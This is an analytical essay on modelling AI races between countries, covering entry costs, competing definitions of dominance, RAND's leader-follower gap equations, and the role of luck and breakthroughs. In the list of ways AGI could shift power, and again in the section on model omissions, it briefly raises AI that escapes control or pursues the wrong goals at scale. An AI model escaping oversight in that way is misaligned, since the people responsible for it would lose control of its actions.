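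The largest system in the data, built by Elon Musk's xAI, had about $7 billion of hardware, and the hardware cost of leading systems was doubling every year. At that rate, a leading system would have cost about $14 billion in March 2026. That is more than three times what private investors put into AI companies in either India or Germany in 2025, but less than half a percent of either country's annual output, so both governments could afford one.

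To remain a competitor, a country would have to pay for each new generation of systems, not just one, and find chips, electricity and experienced researchers. In the contest, these inputs affect the unit cost, and a high unit cost can keep a country out even when it could easily afford to enter. On the available figures, the United States and China clearly pay the cost of entry now. Several other rich countries could pay it, but would probably need to share the cost or specialise to make entry worthwhile.

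Companies, rather than governments, make most of these decisions. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies' choices. In most of the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, states raced through companies, by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships. Chinese companies in the games usually worked closely with their government, while American companies more often acted without their government's knowledge. Even where real governments don't set a company's budget, they influence its costs, for example through subsidies, power supply and export controls.

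Treating each country as one player can change how many leaders a model produces. In the contest with costs of 1, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 3, suppose the country with the lowest cost contains three competing companies, each with a unit cost of 1. Each company ignores the harm its effort does to the other two, so together they invest more than a single national player would. The cost limit for entry falls from 1.8 to 1.37, so the country with a cost of 1.5 drops out, leaving only one foreign rival. The chance that the country with three companies wins rises from 44 to 80 percent.

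## Deciding what counts as dominance

In the contest, a country either pays to compete or stays out, so the competitors are easy to count. But all five countries in Montgomery's simulation stay in the race to the end, so the analyst has to decide how far ahead a country must be to count as dominant. There are at least five ways to do this, and they give different answers for the same run.

Montgomery's first run ended with returns of 1,000 million each for the United States and China (30.2 percent of the total each), 837 million for Germany (25.3 percent), 277 million for India (8.4 percent) and 196 million for Russia (5.9 percent).

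| Test | What a country needs | How many can pass at once | Who passes in run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | A return of one billion | All | United States and China |
| Share | More than half of all returns | One | Nobody |
| Ratio | Twice the return of the next country | One | Nobody |
| Self-widening gap | A lead that keeps growing if left alone | Several, over the same followers | Nobody, once the program freezes the leaders |
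| Decisive strategic advantage | The power to override all rivals | One | The model can't show this |

### Levels, shares and ratios

An absolute level of dominance doesn't measure how a country compares with the others. If run 1 had continued for about another year, all five countries would have reached a billion, because the program freezes each country that gets there while the rest keep growing. All five would then count as dominant, with 20 percent of returns each.

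The one billion threshold also puts Germany in the same category as Russia, although Germany earns more than four times as much as Russia and only 16 percent less than the leaders. With a threshold of 800 million, the same final returns would make Germany dominant in all ten runs instead of seven. An absolute threshold makes sense if reaching it has an effect regardless of what rivals do, such as letting a country afford the next generation of AI systems. Montgomery gives no such reason for choosing a billion.

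A share threshold limits how many countries can pass it. Only one can have more than half of all returns, and at most three can have more than 30 percent. But no country can have a majority in any of the ten runs, because the program caps each country's returns at a billion and at least two countries reach the cap every time.

The cap and the freeze also hide how far ahead the leaders are. Under the program's rules, countries above 900 million grow by 20 percent a month. If the leaders had kept growing at that rate after reaching a billion, and the United States had reached it six months before the end and China one month before, they would have finished with 3.0 and 1.2 billion. With the other three countries unchanged, the American share would have been 54 percent. Montgomery doesn't report when each country reached a billion, so the two leaders may not have been level.

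The ratio test fails whenever two countries tie for first place, even if they have 49 percent each. Looking for the largest drop in the ranking is more informative. In run 1, China earns 1.2 times as much as Germany, Germany 3.0 times as much as India, and India 1.4 times as much as Russia. This method gives three leaders, whereas Montgomery's test gives two.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists often summarise a whole set of shares with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. For run 1 it is

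0.302² + 0.302² + 0.253² + 0.084² + 0.059² = 0.257

The index is the chance that two units of return, picked at random, belong to the same country. One divided by the index gives the number of equal countries that would produce the same score, which is 3.9 here. The five countries began the race with an index of 0.201, equivalent to almost exactly five equal countries, so the race concentrated returns only moderately. In the example without the cap or the freeze, the equivalent number of countries would fall to 2.7.

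American regulators use the index to judge mergers. They measure shares in percent, so run 1 would score 2,570 and a monopoly 10,000. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. That threshold can't identify dominance in a model with five countries, because five equal competitors already score 2,000. It is also partly a convention. Regulators used 1,800 from 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Montgomery's countries start the race above the current threshold but below the 2010 one.

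Very different races can also have the same index. In run 1, two countries tie for first place with a third close behind, and the index is 0.257. It would also be 0.257 if one country had 41 percent of returns and the other four had just under 15 percent each, although the leader's share would then be almost three times that of any rival.

### Gaps that widen by themselves

Sytsma defines dominance as a decisive economic advantage, which a country has if feedback keeps widening its lead and no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time. Sytsma uses a 100-fold difference in income only to classify simulated runs.

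The size of the lead matters much less under this definition. In the minimal model, suppose one country is ten times as capable as its rival, but the log gap between them shrinks by 10 percent a year. In a second race, the leader is only 1 percent ahead, but the log gap grows by 40 percent a year. After fifteen years, the first leader is 1.6 times as capable as its rival, and the second is 4.7 times as capable. Only the second leader could have a decisive economic advantage, even though its lead is the smaller one for more than a decade.

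A table of final returns can't show which way a gap is moving, so the modeller has to look at the rules. In Montgomery's program, a country with 30.2 percent of returns grows by 13.0 percent a month at full investment, and one with 5.9 percent grows by 10.6 percent. The gap between the United States and Russia therefore widens until the United States reaches a billion. The program then stops the United States from growing, and Russia starts to catch up. The American lead therefore stops being self-reinforcing, as Sytsma defines it, when Montgomery declares the United States dominant.

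### The power to override everyone

The most demanding test is the "decisive strategic advantage" defined in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", even if it doesn't want to dominate. Only one actor can have such an advantage, though it could be an alliance.

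It is unclear how large a lead this would take. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), participants considered an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant objected that it would only need to overpower the right targets, such as the main armies. Another replied that after a 1,000-fold increase the project would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than to let it steal theirs.

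Historical examples didn't settle the argument. A few hundred Spanish soldiers brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, but they had many local allies, and European diseases did much of the damage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, and one participant thought it could have used them to dominate the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

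The standard also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 could not do so today, and that dominating rivals may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, since it may require being safe from retaliation. A model with only investment and returns cannot represent this.

### From capability to power

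In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, Jacob Stokes argues that neither the United States nor China would become dominant just by building AGI, which many discussions of an AI race treat as the finishing line. The country would also have to apply AGI to tasks that produce wealth, power or influence, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes expects this to prove unworkable in some cases.

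Suppose AI can do a job for $50 an hour that people do for $40. The AI has reached human level, but the country gains nothing from using it. If cheaper chips later bring the cost down to $20, the country gains a great deal, even though its AI is no more capable. A threshold based on capability would count the AI reaching human level but not the later drop in cost.

Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries:

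- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information people see
- new military capabilities
- AI that escapes control or pursues the wrong goals on a large scale
- political effects that follow from all this

These need not favour the country with the best AI, which could be the first to lose control of it. Stokes also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, in which case governments could not tell when a rival had reached it. He recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which would be pointless if China had already won by doing so.

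A country can also have less capable AI but use it better. If the leader's AI has a capability of 100 and reaches a fifth of the economy, while the follower's has 80 and reaches two fifths, the follower may well gain more. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, makes this case for China, which accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. However, robots are only an indirect sign of how widely a country will use advanced AI.

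In some tasks, AI already adds to military power. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a test of an American targeting system in which 20 people matched the speed and efficiency of a unit of 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But the system depends on satellites, data and weapons that the United States already had. A country with the same AI and no missiles would gain far less from choosing targets quickly.

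Späth also argues that the United States and China are competing for first place, while other countries mainly need AI that is good enough for their purposes, which they can get without building the most advanced models. By that standard, Germany's 837 million in run 1 might be a success, depending on what Germany needs AI for.

### Leads that might convert themselves

The main reply is that sufficiently advanced AI would do the converting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a country that has the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in a data centre and could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and making drones. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing American marines from the Second World War.

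For that comparison to hold, military technology would have to advance more than 150 times as fast as it did over the roughly 500 years that separate the two armies. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a century of military progress in less than a decade. That is a bold prediction, but the pace is still far too slow for Amodei's comparison. At ten times the normal speed, a three-year lead equals 30 years of normal progress, which is more like an army from 1945 facing one from 1915. The 93-day delay that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model would amount to two and a half years.

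Aschenbrenner also expects automated labour to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If two equal economies grew by 30 and 3 percent a year, the faster one would be ten times as large after a decade. The slower country would struggle to resist the leader, even if the leader converted its wealth into military power rather inefficiently. But this assumes that the slower economy goes without the new technology for the whole decade.

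Davidson's appendix to *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI. The company would control almost all of the world's thinking power, but it would still need factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later considered faster doubling more plausible, because the company might have AI well beyond AGI by then.

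A country can therefore turn a lead in capability into dominance if the lead lasts longer than the conversion takes. AI could very quickly shorten the time needed for planning and design, but factories, armies and alliances would probably take longer to change. A modeller who treats reaching a capability threshold as dominance assumes that the conversion takes no time.

### Reporting the result

Reporting every country's uncapped share at the end of each run is best, because readers can then apply whichever test suits their question. If the model also has a threshold, its value needs a reason. Davidson's threshold of half of world output has one, because the rest of the world could outgrow a bloc with less than half. His figure of 99 percent only describes how large the leader's share might become.

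The 30 percent threshold in American merger law has a looser basis. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that a 30 percent share clearly threatened competition, but did not try to find the smallest share that would. Regulators use the figure, together with the rise in the Herfindahl index, to decide which mergers to presume illegal. Companies can still challenge that presumption, but a simulation that picks a winner at 30 percent has no step for reviewing the result.

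A modeller who has no good reason to choose one threshold can at least try several. In each of Montgomery's ten runs, at least one country ends with more than 25 percent of all returns. Raising the threshold to 30 percent leaves only two runs with a dominant country, and raising it to 35 percent leaves none.

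## RAND's model of a leader and a follower

RAND published Sytsma's model in February 2026. It follows a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, through 20 years in which AI can do any work that people can. It tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware separately, whereas the minimal model uses a single number for each country's AI.

### From the gaps to income

Every gap is in logarithms, so a gap of 0 means that the two are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. Sytsma calculates the gap in income per person, *y*, from three others:

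*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

The technology gap, *x*, measures how much more a unit of labour produces in the leader's economy. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more labour the leader has per person, counting both people and AI workers as labour. The capital gap, *k*, covers factories, buildings and anything else that isn't specific to AI. The weight of 0.3 is capital's usual share of national income.

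Suppose the leader has three AI workers for every person and the follower has one, and each AI worker does as much work as a person. The leader then has four units of labour per person and the follower has two. If better technology also makes each of the leader's units 1.5 times as productive as the follower's, the leader's labour is three times as productive per person.

The effect on income depends on how quickly capital adjusts. With fast capital, investors immediately build the extra factories that more productive labour can use, so the leader earns three times as much as the follower. With slow capital, the factories have to come out of savings, and the capital gap follows the income gap with a delay:

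d*k*/d*t* = δ(*y* − *k*)

Here δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If δ is 0.1, the leader earns 2.2 times as much as the follower at first, and about 2.5 times as much after ten years.

### The three equations

The other gaps change according to these rules, in which *h* is the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy that run AI:

d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β*z*

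d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ(*z* − *h*)

d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The term with τ applies only when *z* is larger than *h*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Yearly head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
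| λ₃ | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning: how much a deployment gap adds to the technology gap | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a technology gap adds to the deployment gap | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income gap adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| δ | Yearly wear on ordinary capital | 0.07 to 0.12 |

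The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. If φ is 0.5, the leader's technology pulls ahead by 65 percent in a year. After that, the other terms determine whether the lead lasts. A negative λ means the gap shrinks on its own, for example because the follower copies the leader. A positive λ₁ means better AI speeds up the leader's research.

#### Where the numbers come from

Sytsma had some evidence for the decay rates. The technology rates draw on studies of how quickly research loses its value, with a central figure of 15 percent a year. The deployment rates come from smartphones, which took four years to spread from 10 to 50 percent of people, and the hardware rates come from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. No evidence exists for β and ρ, so Sytsma tried values ranging from no effect to a very strong one. If β is 0.9, deploying twice as much AI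 as the follower adds 87 percent to the leader's technology lead in one year.

The upper limit for λ₁ comes from a rough calculation based on Eth and Davidson's work. Better software currently doubles effective computing power every six months, which is growth of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. If automated research quadrupled this rate, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the resulting lead remains after the follower copies the leader. That leaves 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

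However, the calculation gives a constant addition to the gap, like φ, whereas λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. Starting from a twofold lead, the leader's technology becomes 100 times as good as the follower's in almost eight years with a constant addition of 0.5 a year, and in less than four with λ₁ at 0.5. After 20 years, the ratio is about 44,000 with the constant addition, and has more than 6,000 digits with λ₁.

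Sytsma also varies how many people an AI worker can replace, from 1 to 16, because an AI can work 168 hours a week instead of 40 and might be up to four times as efficient. But this ratio doesn't appear in any of the printed equations for how the gaps change, so they give the same results at 1 and at 16.

#### The hardware limit

A country can't run more AI than its hardware allows. Sytsma represents this by slowing the growth of the deployment gap, *z*, whenever it exceeds the hardware gap, *h*. With *z* at 0.8, *h* at 0.5 and τ at 0.4, the limit reduces that growth by 0.12 a year. Only AI that the hardware can run improves technology or produces income, so *h* also replaces *z* in the technology equation and the income formula.

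The limit compares the leader's lead in deployment with its lead in hardware, so it doesn't depend on whether hardware is scarce. If the leader deploys twice as much AI as the follower but has only 1.5 times the hardware, the limit applies, even if both countries have empty data centres. It doesn't apply if the leader is equally far ahead in deployment and hardware, even if both countries are severely short of chips.

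### When hardware is plentiful

Without a hardware limit, the loop between wider use and better AI can run freely. Sytsma calls it a development flywheel.

Suppose the head start is over, the technology gap decays by 0.14 a year and the deployment gap by 0.20. A technology gap of *x* adds ρ*x* a year to the deployment gap, which loses 0.20*z*. The two balance when *z* is ρ*x*/0.20. At that point, learning adds βρ*x*/0.20 a year to the technology gap, which loses 0.14*x*. The lead therefore grows if

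β × ρ > 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028

In general, a lead widens by itself if the rate of learning from deployment, multiplied by the rate at which quality increases deployment, exceeds the product of the two decay rates. If β and ρ, the two gain rates, are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows. If β falls to 0.1, the product is 0.02 and the lead shrinks.

The deployment gap takes time to adjust, so the exact growth rate of the log gaps, once they settle into a steady pattern, is

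−0.17 + √(0.0009 + βρ)

Here −0.17 is the average of the two λs, and 0.0009 is the square of half the difference between them. The log gaps grow by about 3 percent a year when βρ is 0.04 and shrink by about 2.5 percent a year when it is 0.02.

If the log gap grows by only 3 percent a year, the lead widens very slowly for one that is supposed to be decisive. A leader whose income starts 10 percent above the follower's would be only 20 percent ahead after 20 years. For a twofold gap to become 100-fold in that time, the log gap would have to grow by more than 9 percent a year.

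If λ₁ is positive, the lead grows whatever the values of β and ρ, because the technology gap no longer decays. Slow capital doesn't change either result. It delays part of the income gap, but income has no effect on technology or deployment as long as hardware is plentiful.

### When hardware is short

A hardware shortage slows the leader's deployment but does not necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its higher income on chips and data centres. These let it deploy more AI, learn more from deployment and earn still more.

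With fast capital, the income gap is now *x* + *h*. If the hardware gap decays by 0.20 a year, it settles where μ(*x* + *h*) equals 0.20*h*, which makes *h* equal to μ*x*/(0.20 − μ). Learning adds β*h* a year to the technology gap, so the lead grows if

β × μ > 0.14 × (0.20 − μ)

The table applies this to the earlier example, with β and ρ both at 0.2.

| Hardware | μ | Yearly change in the log gaps |
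|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Any | +3% |
| Short | 0.05 | −4% |
| Short | 0.10 | +2% |

With μ at 0.05, the hardware shortage makes the lead shrink when it would otherwise grow. With μ at 0.10, the leader reinvests enough to keep its lead growing, though more slowly than with plentiful hardware. Slow capital adds another delay to the loop and complicates the condition, because hardware then depends on income, which depends on past investment.

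The same thing happens in the scenarios that Sytsma uses to illustrate the model. In the "stable gap" scenario, the decay rates are 0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. With plentiful hardware, the log gaps would grow by about 13 percent a year. Sytsma sets μ at 0.05, so the gaps shrink by about 2 percent a year once hardware is short. In the "development flywheel" scenario, every gap decays by 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The leader then gains about as much income over 20 years as in a scenario with self-reinforcing technology. This shows that such a route exists in the model, at values of β and ρ that would be extraordinary in practice.

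Sytsma bases μ on the share of national income that a country might spend on AI infrastructure, from 0.3 percent to a wartime 10 percent. The low end reflects worldwide cloud spending of $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 percent of world output if it continued for a year. Haranas reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) that a different research firm put quarterly spending at $168 billion a year later, which would be closer to 0.7 percent.

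But a share of income is a poor guide to μ, which measures how much faster the leader's hardware grows because the leader is richer. If both countries spend 10 percent of their income on hardware instead of 1 percent, the gap between them needn't change. For the same reason, the savings rate drops out of Sytsma's equation for slow capital. If hardware followed that equation, μ would equal the decay rate of the hardware gap. The right side of the condition above would then be zero, and any learning would make the lead grow. Hardware may therefore protect a leader more often than it does in the simulations.

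### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of head start and capital speed, and drew each of the other parameters uniformly at random from a range. The columns below give the share of runs where the lead shrinks, where it counts as self-widening but the income gap stays below 100-fold, and where the gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years.

| Head start | Capital | Shrinks | Widens, below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
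|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The lead shrinks in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start is, because in the equations a head start affects the size of the lead but not the strength of the feedback. With a longer head start or fast capital, more of the self-widening leads reach 100-fold before the run ends.

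A 100-fold income gap is extreme. To reach it in 20 years from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year. This spending comparison assumes equal populations, because the equations describe income per person. If the United States led China, which has about four times as many people, a 100-fold gap per person would be roughly a 25-fold gap in total output.

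#### Which feedback was responsible

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 have a positive λ₁, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing. That share is high partly because most of the range for λ₁ lies above zero. METR's finding that AI is speeding up development at Anthropic, which KSL reported, makes a positive λ₁ more plausible but doesn't show how large it should be.

Another 80 runs reach 100-fold by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two do so through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel tends to lead to a hardware shortage. In the example with β and ρ at 0.2, a technology gap of 1 eventually comes with a deployment gap of 0.86. Even with μ at 0.1, the top of its range, the hardware gap would reach only 0.80, so the hardware limit would start to apply.

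According to Sytsma's essay, runs with self-reinforcing technology take a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap, and the fastest take three years. Runs without it take about 14.5 years. Sytsma infers that China's capacity for large-scale deployment and construction could help it gain an economic advantage without the best AI models. The simulations show only that this is possible, since 82 runs are about 2 percent of the total.

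#### Self-widening leads that stay small

Halving the 100-fold threshold would add only about one percentage point to the count, because most self-widening leads that miss it fall far short. In those runs, the leader's income at year 20 is on average 1.3 times the follower's.

This average is surprisingly low. With average draws, a six-month head start already produces a 1.6-fold income gap under fast capital, so many of these supposedly self-widening leads must have narrowed later. One possible reason is that a lead can meet the condition for growth while hardware is plentiful, then start to shrink when the hardware limit applies. Whatever the cause, a run that Sytsma classifies as diverging doesn't necessarily end with the leader far ahead.

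### When the follower intervenes

Sytsma also simulates what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. The interventions change the parameters for the rest of the 20 years.

"Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of new capacity. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, strengthens the hardware limit by 40 percent, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and platform restrictions to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λ₂ by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

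| Intervention | Strength | 100-fold gap averted, with self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap averted, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | Under 1% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 1% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

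When medium denial does not prevent a 100-fold gap, it delays the gap by an average of 0.9 years if technology is self-reinforcing and 4.9 years if it is not.

Most of this follows from the equations. If λ₁ is 0.3, medium denial lowers it to 0.26, and the lead still grows by itself. Without self-reinforcing technology, several modest changes can add up to a reversal. In the earlier example of a hardware shortage with μ at 0.10, medium denial changes the growth of the log gaps from about 2 percent a year to a decline of about 4 percent. Under medium containment the gaps keep growing, because the condition for a self-widening lead does not depend on ρ or λ₂ when hardware is short, and only the small cut in β makes any difference. The percentages for runs without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 runs, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance.

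Sytsma concludes that the timing of a follower's intervention may matter more than its force. In runs with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial averts a 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if it begins early, compared with 12 percent if it begins at a fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing technology, however, starting strong denial earlier makes little difference, while strong denial that begins at a fivefold gap succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

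Acting early helps mainly because the lower growth rate then applies for longer. Sytsma attributes the benefit to weaker feedback while the gap is small, but the equations are linear, so the log gap settles into the same percentage growth at any size while the parameters and the hardware limit stay the same. Suppose an intervention cuts the growth of the log gap from 20 to 16 percent a year. If the follower starts it when the gap is twofold, it delays a 100-fold gap by 2.4 years, compared with 0.9 years if the follower starts it when the gap is tenfold.

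It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could do any of this. The United States has been able to restrict China's access to chips because it and its allies control much of the supply. In the model, the follower imposes the restrictions at no cost to itself, and the leader neither retaliates nor looks for other suppliers.

### What the model leaves out

#### People who are still needed

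Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. This is stronger than assuming that AI can do every job, because it also requires an AI to replace the same number of people in each job. If an AI can replace ten programmers, it must also be able to replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Under this assumption, a shortage of human workers never limits production, because a country can add AI workers instead.

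In an appendix, Sytsma replies that dominance doesn't depend on perfect substitution. The reply uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily AI can take the place of people. Perfect substitution means that σ is infinite. If *A* is the amount of AI labour per person, a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises total effective labour by *s* percent, where

*s* = *A*^ε/(1 + *A*^ε), with ε = (σ − 1)/σ

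Suppose σ is 2, so ε is 0.5. When AI does as much work as people, *A* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, so 10 percent more AI adds about 5 percent to effective labour. When AI does 100 times as much, *s* is 0.91, and extra AI counts for almost as much as it would under perfect substitution. Human labour may therefore slow the leader at first, but the effect fades as AI does more of the work. When very little AI is deployed, extra AI can be worth more than it would be under perfect substitution, because the first AI workers complement the people already there.

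This reply works only if σ is greater than 1. If σ is 0.5, ε is −1, and *s* falls towards zero as AI spreads. With 100 units of AI labour per person, 10 percent more would add only about 0.1 percent to effective labour, because the tasks that still need people would limit the total. The leader could deploy far more AI than the follower and gain very little income from it. Sytsma's formula covers this case, but the appendix doesn't discuss it. The disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do all essential work, and the model assumes an answer.

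#### Parameters that never change

The parameters stay constant for all 20 years, except for the head start and any intervention. Sytsma acknowledges that catch-up might strengthen as the gap widens, in which case the gap would grow very large but eventually level off. The gap in the minimal model also levelled off, but at only 1.65. The final size of the gap would depend on how quickly catch-up strengthens, and there is no estimate of that rate.

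More capable systems might also learn more from each use, as Sytsma suggests, or developers might run out of useful things to learn from deployment. Sytsma assumes that operators keep control of their AI, so the model leaves out the risk that a leader loses its lead through an accident with its own systems.

#### Two blocs that don't choose

The model has only two blocs, so it can produce a single dominant leader or a return to equality, but not an oligopoly. It has no third country that could sell chips to the follower, join the leader or overtake both. The blocs also do not trade goods. If the follower could buy the leader's AI services, it might become much richer while falling further behind in technology.

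Neither bloc in Sytsma's model chooses its strategy. Savings rates are fixed, and the follower invests according to the same formula whether it is slightly behind or nearly out of the race. In the RAND games by Abraham and colleagues and by Root, the players do choose. A later version of Root's game includes preemptive strikes, so a leader might attack a follower that was about to catch up, whereas Sytsma's leader does nothing to stop its advantage from decaying.

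The equations also include no element of chance. After the head start ends, each gap can shrink towards zero but can't fall below it, so the follower can get closer to the leader but never overtake it.

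## How sudden leaders and surprise contenders arise

Sytsma's equations don't allow a follower to overtake. A modeller can make this possible by adding random shocks between close rivals, rare breakthroughs, a new method that makes the leader's experience worth less, or investment that rivals fail to notice or that several countries pool. Montgomery's simulation includes only the random shocks, and Germany rises in it largely because the leaders drop out of the total.

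### Luck between close rivals

The simplest rule adds a random number to each country's log capability every month. Suppose these shocks are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.03, so about two thirds of them change capability by less than 3 percent. The monthly change in the gap between two countries' log capabilities then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or 0.042. Over 24 months, the total change in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2 × √24, or 0.208.

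A 10 percent lead is a log gap of 0.095, or 0.46 of that standard deviation. With no feedback or catch-up, the follower has about a 32 percent chance of being ahead after two years. If the lead is 50 percent, the gap is 1.95 standard deviations and the chance falls to about 3 percent.

A modeller will find more surprises by checking every month instead of only the last, or by counting several followers instead of one. The follower that starts 10 percent behind has about a 56 percent chance of being ahead in at least one of the 24 months. If three followers all start 10 percent behind, the chance that at least one of them is ahead at the end is also about 56 percent. A simulation with several close followers will therefore produce a surprise contender in most runs, even if its rules favour none of them.

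### How feedback makes early luck permanent

Adding the same shocks to the minimal model shows how feedback changes the effect of luck. The table gives the chance that a follower facing an initial 10 percent lead is later ahead.

| Yearly change in the log gap, apart from luck | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 35% | 42% | 49% |
| None | 32% | 39% | 44% |
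| Grows by 40% | 23% | 26% | 26% |

Without feedback, the starting lead matters less over time, and the odds move towards even. When gaps grow by themselves, the follower's chance stops rising after about five years, because whichever country is in front by then is usually too far ahead for later shocks to matter. Luck in the first year accounts for about half of the variance in who wins, and luck in the first two years for about three quarters.

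Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* how small random events can commit a whole economy to one technology, which may not be the best one. Economists call this lock-in. In the model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

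Suppose an adopter's preference is worth 5.5 and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. Once A is six adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and A wins the rest of the market. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, so A's chance of winning is

(A's lead + 6)/12

If the first three arrivals prefer A, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 percent. When A and B start level, the market takes 36 arrivals on average to settle, however many people arrive later. A tutorial, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, treats the process as the same kind of random walk, but its formula for even odds mistakenly gives B's chance of winning instead of A's.

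In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) compared this with diminishing returns, where the technology that is behind becomes more attractive, so early luck averages out and the two technologies split the market evenly. The technologies can also share the market if returns increase at first but then level off, which is one way for a race model to produce a lasting oligopoly.

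Once a market has locked in, a subsidy for the losing technology has no effect unless it is large enough to displace the winner. However, nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody cuts prices or spends money to avoid losing. Governments can do both, so lock-in between countries is probably weaker.

### Rare breakthroughs

A model can represent breakthroughs by giving each country a small chance every month of a large jump in capability. If a breakthrough doubles capability and each country has one about every 44 years, monthly changes have the same variance as with the small shocks. However, the follower's chance of being ahead after two years is very different.

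| Leader's starting advantage | Small monthly shocks | Rare breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4% |

With breakthroughs, the size of the lead makes no difference as long as it is less than twofold, because one extra breakthrough can overcome it. The result depends heavily on how often breakthroughs occur. If each country has a 2 percent chance of one every month, the figure in the last column rises from 4 to 26 percent.

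A sudden leader may not stay in front for long. If rivals close 60 percent of the gap in log capability every year and there is no feedback, a country that jumps to twice its rivals' capability is only 32 percent ahead a year later.

In race theory, a breakthrough by the follower can also make the leader give up. Fudenberg and colleagues model a two-stage patent race in which a firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. Suppose the leader makes the preliminary invention at a rate of 0.30 a year and the follower at 0.25. The follower then makes the preliminary invention first 45 percent of the time. When it does, it leapfrogs the leader by becoming the favourite to win the patent.

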